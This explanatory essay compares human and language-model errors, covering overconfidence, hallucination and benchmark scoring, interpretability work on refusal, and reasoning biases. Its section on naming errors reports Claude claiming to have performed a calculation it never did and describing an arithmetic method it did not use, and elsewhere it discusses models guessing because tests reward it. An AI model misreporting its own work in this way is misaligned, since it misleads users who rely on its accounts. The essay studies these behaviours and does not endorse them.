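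The study distinguishes two gaps between a model's answer probabilities and readers' ratings of its answers. The calibration gap is the difference between their averages, so it is 15 points if the model's probabilities average 65% and the readers' ratings average 80%. The discrimination gap is how much better the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones than the readers' ratings do. The study found both gaps. Readers overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations, and longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

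When the researchers then had the models reword their explanations to express doubt when an answer had a low probability, both gaps narrowed. This is the study's most useful result for the comparison with people, because it means that some of the doubt missing from the text was present in the answer probabilities. Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* draws a similar distinction between failing to monitor uncertainty and failing to communicate it.

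People have the same trouble with one another. *The overconfidence of LLMs*, the Psychonomic Society's interview with Cash and his co-author Daniel Oppenheimer, gives the example of a trivia team with two competing answers, which will probably write down the one from its more confident member. But friends can learn that one of them always sounds sure, and most people hesitate when they're guessing, which a model trained to write in one even tone may not do. Steyvers and colleagues did not include human advisers, so their results do not show whether readers overrate a chatbot more than they would a person who wrote the same words.

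### Students who guess

To explain why a model answers even when its probabilities are low, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess on hard exam questions. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Their argument combines a proof about pre-training with a claim about how developers grade models afterwards.

The proof connects writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors. We can use a model to sort the pile by calling a statement true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If many errors end up on the "true" side, the model is giving them substantial probability and will sometimes write them. If many true statements end up on the "error" side, the probability they should have had has gone elsewhere, mostly to errors. This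 leads to a lower limit:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For someone's birthday it is 1/364, or about 0.003. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. Pre-training tends to make this mismatch small. If a model sorts birthdays wrongly 10% of the time and δ is close to zero, at least 19.7% of the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

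Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), argued that good text predictors should produce such errors even under ideal conditions.

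The proof does not show that invention is inevitable. A program that looked up birthdays in a table and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent one, but it would predict text poorly, so its δ would be large. The proof also assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. The rule of thumb is of little use for outdated recall, since a fact such as Nicolás Maduro's presidency appears many times in the training text.

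Developers can teach a model to abstain after pre-training, so Kalai and colleagues need their second claim to explain why models still guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 60% chance of being right then earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess averages 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points. With a penalty of k points, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 75% when k is 3.

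Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They want developers to change the scoring of these tests and state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, because another specialised hallucination test would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

This claim assumes that developers train or select models to do well on such tests, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. The remedy also assumes that a model can distinguish an answer that is 60% likely to be right from one that is 90% likely. A penalty would do little to reduce errors that come with low uncertainty, as many outdated answers do. In *The Conversation* in September 2025, the computer scientist Wei Xing argued that if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to 30% of questions, many users would leave for a chatbot that always answered.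 This commercial objection concerns whether companies would adopt the remedy and doesn't count against the explanation. It may add to the explanation, since users who prefer an answer reward guessing just as the tests do.

### A test that penalises wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test with a penalty of this kind, introduced in a 2025 paper. Like Kalai and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience* blames factual errors partly on tests that measure only accuracy. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so k is 1 and a model should answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

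In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (revised October 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly seven in ten of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and only 5% wrong. It abstained or gave a partial answer far more often than Claude Fable 5.1 did.

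The hallucination rate is misleading on its own, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but it was not among the top three for net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. In June, according to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The easiest way for a small model to reach such a rate is to decline nearly every question.

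On the older version of the test, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports a hallucination rate of about 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 was also the most accurate model at the time. Differences this large suggest that how often a model guesses depends heavily on how its developer trained it, which must be true for Kalai and colleagues' argument to hold. They do not show that ordinary grading caused GPT-5.5 to guess. Most of the researchers who had proposed the remedy months earlier were also from OpenAI, the company that developed GPT-5.5.

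The exam comparison explains behaviour by incentives, so it belongs to Marr's computational level. A student who guesses has usually read the marking scheme and decided to take the risk, but a model can learn to guess without any step resembling that decision, because training made answers more likely than refusals.

### Familiar names and familiar sums

The step that determines whether to answer at all is a better place to look for a shared mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers searched the model's internal numbers for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

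The researchers found that Claude declines to answer by default. One group of features is active for any question and leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When the question names someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the refusal. For the invented name Michael Batkin, those features stay inactive and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude consistently claimed that Batkin played chess.

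The same thing can happen without any interference, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The name alone may suppress the refusal, and the model then produces something plausible. For example, when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write.

People seem to use a similar shortcut. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), the psychologists Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter gave people problems such as 23 × 27, repeating some until the answers became familiar. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) describes the procedure. Participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it, too little time to find the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin their reply if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose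 to calculate. Correct retrievals earned much more than correct calculations.

Their choices were usually good, but some of the problems were designed to mislead them. People who had repeatedly seen 23 × 27 might now see 23 + 27, whose answer they had never learned. They were just as likely to think they knew this answer as the answer to the original problem, so familiar numbers were enough to make them feel they knew it.

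Another possible explanation was that participants mistook the trap for the original sum and began to recall its answer, so the feeling came from an answer, though the wrong one. Schunn and colleagues tested this with 25 people. For certain sums, the screen went blank right after the choice five times out of seven, so participants saw the sum often but rarely worked out its answer. They still became more likely to choose retrieval as they saw the sum more often, which supports familiarity as the cause. In a second experiment, the effect lasted at least 24 hours.

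Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found a similar split with pairs of words. Making the first word more familiar strengthened people's feeling that they would know the second, but did not help them recall it. Having people generate the second word themselves improved recall without strengthening the feeling. In another of their experiments, with general-knowledge questions, familiarity with the answer mattered too. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that the question's familiarity affects the feeling early, and that whatever comes to mind about the answer affects it later, but only if the question was familiar enough for people to keep searching.

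In both Claude and the participants, recognising part of the question makes an attempt to answer more likely, even when the answer is missing. Both findings rest on experiments that changed the suspected cause, by repeating sums for the participants and activating features in Claude. The likeness is therefore much stronger than if both had only given the same wrong answer.

However, the participants were choosing between two ways of finding an answer, while Claude was either answering or refusing. Someone who fails to remember 23 + 27 can still notice and say so, whereas Claude invents an answer in the cases Anthropic describes. Claude's default refusal, which comes from post-training, also has no counterpart in the arithmetic experiments. Anthropic studied only one small model with short prompts, and it cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may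 introduce artefacts.

Nobody appears to have run Schunn and colleagues' experiment on a model. A researcher could invent a hundred people, add each name to a model's training text between one and a thousand times in sentences that reveal nothing about the person, such as entries in an attendance list, and then ask the model what each person does for a living. If familiarity alone suppresses refusal, the most frequent names should activate the "known entity" features most strongly, and the model should invent jobs for those people most often. The researcher could also add one true fact about half of the people to look for Koriat and Levy-Sadot's later stage, and test whether the model became better at refusing questions about everything else.

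### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Writers disagree about what to call a model's false statements, and each popular name compares the model to a person in a different state.

A hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. In *Just noise in the neurons*, von Csefalvay objects to using the word for language models because they have no senses, and so no perception to go wrong. The objection is fair for an invented birthday, which the model produces from its weights. The word is better suited to errors in which a model misdescribes its input, as Gemini did when it reported signs of forgery in Karpathy's genuine images.

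Calling model errors confabulation, in the neurological sense, likens them to failures of memory rather than perception. The word is appealing because it implies no intention to deceive. But confabulating patients often draw on real memories from the wrong period, like Armin Schnider's patient who wanted to feed her grown-up child. A model that recalls outdated information is closer to this than one that invents an answer, yet researchers such as Elbadry and colleagues use the word only for answers that were never true.

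Psychologists also apply the word to healthy people who give mistaken explanations of their own behaviour, and here the likeness is easier to demonstrate. Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while another determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests this is because Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

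The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for what someone says without caring whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's output better than "hallucination" does, because its makers designed it to produce convincing text rather than to report the truth. Anthropic uses the term for one particular behaviour. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one.

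The word "bullshitting" suits the invented calculation but not every false answer. Claude refuses to answer by default, and the features that lift the refusal respond to familiarity, which usually accompanies knowledge. If Claude were entirely indifferent to truth, it should be as ready to describe Michael Batkin as Michael Jordan. A wrong answer about Karpathy's papers therefore looks more like the result of an unreliable check than of no check. Anthropic uses "confabulate" for this kind of error and "bullshitting" for the invented calculation.

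In a 2023 article in *PNAS*, Massimo Stella, Thomas Hills and Yoed Kenett argued that psychologists who study language models should also look for biases that people do not have, and they counted models' overconfidence among these. Later experiments support them only in part. Stated confidence that responds too little to difficulty is common in both people and models, and needs no special explanation in either. But people do not normally identify only one of 20 drawings and then estimate that they got 14 right. An experimenter who looked only for human kinds of overconfidence would have no category for that error.

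## Biases in reasoning tasks, in people and in models

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, not by whether the conclusion follows. Psychologists study this with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever both premises are true.

### A valid argument for a false conclusion

The syllogism "All mammals live on land; all whales are mammals; therefore, all whales live on land" is valid, even though its conclusion is false. If both premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well. The first premise is false, but validity does not depend on whether the premises are true. Someone who calls this argument invalid has probably judged the conclusion instead of the reasoning.

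The opposite mistake is to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true. All mammals breathe air and all whales breathe air, but it doesn't follow that all whales are mammals. By the same reasoning, crows would be mammals, since they breathe air too.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All mammals breathe air. All whales are mammals. So all whales breathe air. | All mammals live on land. All whales are mammals. So all whales live on land. |
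| Invalid | All mammals breathe air. All whales breathe air. So all whales are mammals. | All mammals breathe air. All crows breathe air. So all crows are mammals. |

Belief and logic agree in the top left and bottom right of the table, and conflict in the other two cells. The content effect is the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of problem. Someone who gets 90% right when belief and logic agree and 55% right when they conflict has a content effect of 35 percentage points. Logically, the effect should be zero, because validity depends only on the form of an argument.

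In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time (cited in Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, 2022). Participants also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

Judging an argument by its conclusion is often useful outside the laboratory. An argument for an absurd conclusion usually has a false premise, so people rarely lose anything by rejecting it. In the experiment, this habit is a mistake because the task is only to judge whether the argument is valid.

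### Content effects in early models

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether language models have the same bias. They used five models from 2022 and 2023: Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The results therefore describe older models. The researchers wrote new problems, which the models could not have seen in training, and gave the same problems to people in 2023.

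The people and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed, mainly because they tended to answer "valid" when the conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed. People and three of the models distinguished valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusion was unbelievable. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 did not, and based their answers mostly on believability.

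These are averages over groups of problems. Within each group, syllogisms that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models. The reported test statistic corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.26, so people's results account for about 7% of the remaining variation in the models' accuracy. The true link may be stronger, because each participant judged only one syllogism, so few people judged each problem. The models were also less confident about syllogisms that took people longer, but that correlation was only about 0.11.

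Another of their tests, the selection task, shows a limit to the similarity. Peter Wason introduced the task in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The participant has to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right choice is D and 7, since a 7 with a D on its back would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule, yet most people show what psychologists call matching bias and choose D and 3, the two cards that the rule mentions.

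People do much better when the rule is familiar. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly choose beer and 16. Lampinen and colleagues found an advantage for realistic rules in all five models, though it was only borderline in two. Among their human participants, the advantage appeared mainly in the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, while the rest did no better than chance.

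However, the models made the matching error less often than people did, and more often chose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. As with Anna and Emil, two systems can find the same problems hard and still make different mistakes.

Even that difference depended partly on the scoring. The researchers scored each possible answer by how much the question raised its probability above a baseline. When they used raw probabilities instead, the models' wrong card choices were sometimes more like people's, but several models also classified every syllogism as valid. The content effects appeared with both scoring methods, so they are better established than the details of the errors.

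Some slightly later models solved a version of the selection task. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 100 attempts, while Llama 3 70B gave the usual human answer in 76. The task is famous, so the successful models may have learned the answer from their training text.

### Wrong answers that people do not give

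Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models tasks from psychology. The models often answered incorrectly, but many of their wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. They also responded inconsistently to the same task.

Both findings can be true because a content effect is a difference in accuracy between two sets of problems, which doesn't show which wrong answer a model chose. Syllogisms have only one wrong answer, but other problems have many. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. A model that answers 15 cents is also wrong, but it doesn't show the human bias.

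A single answer is weak evidence if the model answers inconsistently. Suppose a model's answer is 10 cents in four out of ten attempts, 5 cents in three and something else in three. An experimenter who asks once could conclude that the model has the human bias, reasons correctly or makes errors of its own.

Nicolas Yax, Hernán Anlló and Stefano Palminteri also published a comparison in 2024, using new versions of classic problems. Most of the models they tested made errors that resembled human ones, but these errors had almost disappeared in the newest models. People and models responded differently to the same attempts to improve their reasoning. This is evidence against a shared mechanism, since the same remedy would probably help both if their errors had the same cause. It is not conclusive, because an instruction that changes how a person approaches a problem may not have that effect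 on a model.

A forecasting experiment by Bini and colleagues gives another example. It uses a series of numbers in which each value is a fraction of the previous one plus random noise:

next value = ρ × current value + noise

Suppose each value in a series is, on average, ρ times the one before. If ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. People tend to overestimate ρ, so they might say 30, as if ρ were 0.6. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the best forecast when predicting one step ahead, but overestimated ρ when predicting five steps ahead, as people do. When the researchers gave these models a more detailed description of how the series worked, even their one-step forecasts became biased. In an earlier experiment by other economists, the same extra information had not changed people's forecasts.

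### Fallacies predicted by a theory

An experimenter who decides after the fact which mistakes look human can find a resemblance almost anywhere. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using a theory to predict the human mistake in advance. They chose the erotetic theory of reasoning (from the Greek word for questioning), which Philipp Koralus, one of the researchers, developed with Salvador Mascarenhas.

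One of Koralus's examples illustrates the theory. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. In earlier research, about 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace, but it does not.

According to the theory, people treat the first sentence as a question about which of two situations is real. They take "Sally has a king" as the answer because the king appears only in the first situation, so they discard the second and conclude that Mary has an ace. But Sally could also have a king in the second situation. If Sally has a king, John a queen, Peter a jack and Mary a two, every statement in the problem is true and Mary has no ace.

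Discarding alternatives early saves effort and often gives the right answer. People can recover from a mistake by asking a further question that brings back a discarded alternative, such as whether John might have the queen after all. Koralus has proved that this kind of reasoning gets closer to the standards of rationality as people ask more such questions.

Richardson and colleagues used a computer version of the theory to generate problems in which the predicted conclusion was a fallacy. After discarding 17 faulty problems, they had 383. They set them in 12 invented scenarios, such as an alchemist studying imaginary substances, so that real-world beliefs would not affect the answers. They asked 38 models what followed, if anything, and warned them that perhaps nothing did. For each model they calculated:

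fallacy rate = wrong answers that the theory predicts / all wrong answers

They measured capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Models with higher ratings tended to have higher fallacy rates, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Ratings had no relation to how many problems a model got right. The models got 41% of problems right on average, ranging from 19% to 92%.

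A correlation of 0.36 is modest, and chance would produce one this strong in about 3% of such studies. The correlation was higher, at 0.49, among the 19 models for which the researchers had estimates of the computing power used in training. The lack of improvement in accuracy is harder to interpret, because every problem was chosen to mislead people. Richardson and colleagues note that earlier studies found that modern models mostly solve syllogisms correctly, so the result may apply only to misleading problems.

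No people took this test either, so "human-like" here means "predicted by a theory of human reasoning". The correlation could also have a simpler explanation. The researchers kept only problems whose predicted conclusion was a single definite statement. If models with higher ratings give short, definite answers more often, that alone would make their mistakes match the predictions more often.

The researchers also reversed the order of the premises, which doesn't change what follows logically but often prevents the fallacy in people. Someone who hears about Sally's king first can't take it as the answer to a question that hasn't been raised yet. Reversing the order turned between 20% and 88% of a model's fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, and the effect was statistically significant in 27 of the 38 models. This is better evidence of a shared pattern than the correlation,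 because the researchers changed the order themselves and most models responded as people do. Some of the fallacies might have disappeared anyway, since models can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Asking every question twice in the original order would show how many.

### Fewer errors and a larger human-like share

People tend to read a rising fallacy rate as a sign that models are getting worse, or at least more prone to human mistakes. But a rate of this kind can rise while human-like errors become rarer. The numbers below are invented:

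| Result on 200 problems | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 170 | 194 |
| Human-like errors | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Other errors | 90 | 10 | 4 |
| Human-like share of all errors | 25% | 67% | 33% |

Model B is much more accurate than Model A and makes fewer human-like errors, 20 compared with 30. But these are 67% of Model B's errors and only 25% of Model A's, because Model B makes far fewer errors of other kinds. Many of Model A's errors might come from losing track of a premise or misreading the question. A better model avoids those errors, so the ones it still makes are mostly on problems with a tempting wrong answer.

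Model C also avoids most of the tempting answers. Its human-like share falls again, but with only six errors, one more or one fewer would change that share considerably. A researcher who compared only A with B would conclude that capability makes errors more human, while one who compared only B with C would conclude the opposite. Error consistency could give a different result again, because it counts shared right answers as well as shared wrong ones.

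Someone who uses a model without checking its answers cares mainly about how many are wrong, and should prefer Model B to Model A. Someone who checks every answer should also care about the share of errors that are human-like, because people are most likely to miss the mistakes they would make themselves. If a reviewer caught 90% of the other errors and only 30% of the human-like ones, they would remove three-quarters of Model A's errors, leaving 30, but only half of Model B's, leaving 15.

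The models Richardson and colleagues studied do not follow the path from A to B exactly, because those with higher ratings were no more accurate. If accuracy stays the same and the share of errors that are human-like rises, the number of human-like errors should rise too. The researchers found no significant relation between ratings and that number, perhaps because large differences in accuracy between models hid any trend.

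### Human-like preferences and rational beliefs

The kind of question may also affect whether stronger models are more human-like. Bini and colleagues asked 12 models 16 questions from psychology, 100 times each. Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and six concerned preferences, such as choices between gambles. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like or other, using "human-like" for the irrational answer most common among people.

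In one preference question from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, you receive $1,000 and must choose between a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure gain of $500. Most people choose the sure gain. In a second scenario, you receive $2,000 and must choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. Here, most people choose the gamble.

The two choices are the same in terms of final wealth. The gamble leaves you with an extra $1,000 or $2,000, each with a probability of 50%, and the certain option leaves you with an extra $1,500. In expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, each amount of wealth has a value to the person, u, and the person compares:

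- gamble: ½ × u($1,000 more) + ½ × u($2,000 more)
- certain option: u($1,500 more)

These expressions are identical in both scenarios, so someone who prefers the certain option in one should prefer it in the other. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same inconsistent choices as people in all 100 attempts. Llama 3 70B chose the certain option in both scenarios every time.

All four of these models always gave the rational answer to the belief question that tests for the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of expecting a run of heads to make tails more likely. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to each of the ten belief questions but mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions.

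The researchers then compared these four large models with older models from the same companies. The newer models gave human-like answers 27 percentage points more often on preference questions and 33 points less often on belief questions. Large models differed from small ones of the same generation in the same directions, but the 22-point increase in human-like answers on preference questions was not statistically significant.

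The results call for caution because the working paper used only six preference questions and has not been peer reviewed. It appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2022 to 2024, so it doesn't show whether the trend continued. The classification is also questionable in places. Someone who likes risk could gamble in both of Kahneman and Tversky's scenarios and still follow expected utility theory, but the researchers classified this pattern as "other" instead of rational.

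The difference between beliefs and preferences may arise because a probability question has a right answer, which a more capable model is more likely to find, while either choice in a single gamble is defensible. The inconsistency appears only when someone compares the two scenarios. A model also has no money, so its choice may be a prediction of what a person would choose. If so, a model that predicts human behaviour better would give more human-like answers about gambles and more accurate answers about probability, without having any attitude to risk. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback plays a part.

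Attempts to correct the biases had mixed results. Telling the models to act as rational investors increased rational answers by only 4 points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. In another test, on three of the gambling questions, the researchers added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described, and rational answers fell by 29 points. The summary may have prompted those mistakes despite the instruction to avoid them.

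### Soup, stew and turning around

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked about everyday events rather than gambles or logic puzzles. In one problem, soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? In another, Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around. Is Chicago now north or south of him? They gave 433 such problems to 46 models and compared the results with those of 142 people, who answered 55 problems each. They could examine the internal numbers of 42 models and had only API access to the other four.

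People answered correctly 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with a distant city than with a nearby painting, although turning around doesn't change the compass direction of either. When there was coffee on the table, 79% said it would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said this about stew. People who saw the same problems again tended to repeat their mistakes, and some wrote justifications for them, so inattention is not the main explanation.

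The models had trouble with many of the same problems as people. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model from Google, resembled people most. Its results correlated at 0.89 with people's across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, but it got only 61% of the problems right. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% right and resembled people less, because they avoided many of people's mistakes. They are like Model C in the invented table.

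DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, made fewer of the errors but still wrote more on problems that people found harder. A model can therefore need more reasoning on the problems people find harder without giving the same wrong answers.

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that both people and models solve these problems by matching patterns, without using an abstract model of how things work. In an abstract model of directions, it should make no difference whether the object is a city or a painting. Alternatively, people may have the abstract competence but sometimes fail to apply it. Behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right, so the researchers looked inside the models.

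The researchers examined attention heads, the separate components that carry out attention in each layer. They ran a model on a problem such as "The painting is north of Ali", replaced the output of one head with its output for a slightly different problem, and measured the change in the model's answer. Some heads, the content-sensitive ones, mattered more when the researchers changed the object, such as from a painting to a mountain, which should not affect the answer. Others mattered more when the relation changed, such as from north to south, which should affect it.

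The researchers then switched off heads of each kind. Switching off content-sensitive heads quickly made Gemma 4 12B's answers less like people's. Switching off heads sensitive to the relation had less effect than switching off heads at random. The results were similar when they combined data from the 15 models they examined this way. This is good evidence that content-sensitive processing helps make these models' answers human-like.

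The experiment's control heads were chosen at random from all layers, but content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off may disrupt more of the later computation. Choosing control heads from the same layers as the content-sensitive heads would be a fairer comparison, particularly since switching off the content-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate.

Another test used problems that differed only in the object, such as coffee or stew, and again the content-sensitive heads best predicted people's answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the variation within each set of problems came from the object, so heads that respond mainly to the relation had little chance of predicting it.

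These experiments concern the mechanism in models only. The paper's subtitle refers to shared mechanisms in people and models, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't inspect people's mental representations directly. They base their argument that people also match patterns on the similar behaviour of people and models and on the consistency of people's mistakes.

Some of the answers scored as mistakes may also be reasonable. Stories usually mention a stove for a reason, and people heat stew on a stove more often than a cup of coffee. Someone who says the stew gets warmer may be assuming that Ali put it on the stove, and a model trained on ordinary stories could learn the same assumption. That would still be an effect of content, but it would be a reasonable inference about an incomplete story rather than a failure to understand stoves. Adding "Ali leaves the stew on the table" would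 help to distinguish these two explanations. If most people then said "colder", the original answers came mainly from what they had assumed about the story.

### Tasks where thinking does harm

In the studies described so far, researchers looked in models for errors already known in people. An analogy is more useful if it also predicts something about models that nobody has tested. Ryan Liu and colleagues tried to make such a prediction in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024). Models usually do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning before answering. To find out when this would make them do worse, the researchers looked for tasks in which deliberation makes people do worse and tested models on six of them.

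In three tasks, the prediction held:

- Hidden rules: people see strings of letters that follow complicated rules, then judge whether new strings follow them too. They can do this better than chance without being able to state the rules, and trying to work the rules out can make them worse.
- Faces: people who describe a face in words may later find it harder to recognise. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported this in 1990, and later replications found a smaller effect.
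- Exceptions: people learn to sort objects into groups by a rule that has exceptions. Those who try to explain why each object belongs to its group take longer to learn the exceptions.

Models also did worse on these tasks when they reasoned in writing. The largest drop in accuracy was 36.3 percentage points, from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop. Comparisons of the same model with and without written reasoning are better evidence, and they also showed drops.

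In the other three tasks, written reasoning helped some models, harmed others and made no difference to the rest. These tasks involved noticing contradictions, judging how far a glass can tilt before water spills, and choosing between options with many features.

Paul Bartha's warning about critical differences between the two sides of an analogy helps explain the split. A verbal description leaves out much of what distinguishes one face from another, whether a person or a model writes it. But people who deliberate about apartments may lose track of some features because their memory is limited, whereas a model has the whole list in its input. People may also judge the glass most accurately by imagining tilting it, and a model has no experience of moving a glass.

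These explanations are easier to find once the results are known. Six tasks are also too few to establish how well the explanations predict new cases, and the models tested are now old. A stronger test would use more tasks where thinking aloud harms people's performance, such as puzzles that people solve through sudden insight. Before running any model, researchers would write down why the harm occurs in people and whether that reason applies to a model. If written reasoning then harmed models mainly on the tasks the researchers had predicted, the comparison with people would have predictive value even without a shared mechanism.

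## What a human-like error says about how the model was trained

Most of the biases that researchers look for in language models were already known in people, and the models learned from text that people wrote. The models may have picked up the biases from that text, but the similarity alone doesn't establish that they did. The origin of an error matters because one learned from human writing needs a different remedy from one that a developer's rewards produced.

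### The inheritance argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A model makes a certain error.
2. People make the same error, and their writing contains it.
3. The best explanation of the model's error is that it learned the error from that writing.
4. The model therefore inherited the error from people.

The second step is a stronger claim than it seems, because people can make an error in the laboratory without leaving it in their writing. In the decoy effect, for example, more shoppers choose an expensive phone over a cheaper, worse one when the shop also offers a third phone that is clearly worse than the expensive one, even though nobody wants the third. The effect is a difference between shoppers who saw the third phone and shoppers who didn't, so no single sentence about buying a phone contains it. A model might still learn the effect by learning to predict what people buy from a given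 range of options, which is different from copying a mistake.

The third step depends on what other explanations there are. Take belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true. A model could have acquired it in at least four ways, and each leads to a different prediction:

- Copied text: people have written bad arguments for true conclusions and called them sound, and the model learned to do the same. The error should then be most common on topics where the training text contains it, and a model trained without those passages should not make it.
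- A human-like persona: the model predicts what a certain character would say, and an ordinary person would accept the argument. The error should then shrink when the same model writes the words of a careful logician.
- A shared statistical problem: true conclusions usually come with decent arguments, so any learner that is poor at checking logic will do better by relying on the conclusion. The error should then appear even in a model trained on computer-generated arguments that no person wrote, as long as true conclusions usually follow in them.
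- Post-training rewards: people who rate replies may prefer those that agree with their beliefs, and training reinforces that preference. The error should then be weak before post-training and change when the raters or the scoring rules change.

The argument that a model inherits human errors from its training data applies fully only when the model copies an error from text. It applies loosely when the error comes from a persona the model has adopted, since the character resembles people but may make mistakes that nobody wrote down. If the model and people make the same error because they face the same statistical problem, that would be convergence, as when separate species independently evolve similar traits. The model may also have seen the test itself during training, along with its usual wrong answers.

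Several of these origins can contribute to one error. For example, rewards might strengthen a tendency that the model first learned from its training text. Researchers therefore have to change one stage of training at a time and see how the error changes.

### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compares pre-training with instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example requests and replies. It uses two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which normally receive different instruction data. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, consists of single requests and answers covering more than 1,000 language tasks.

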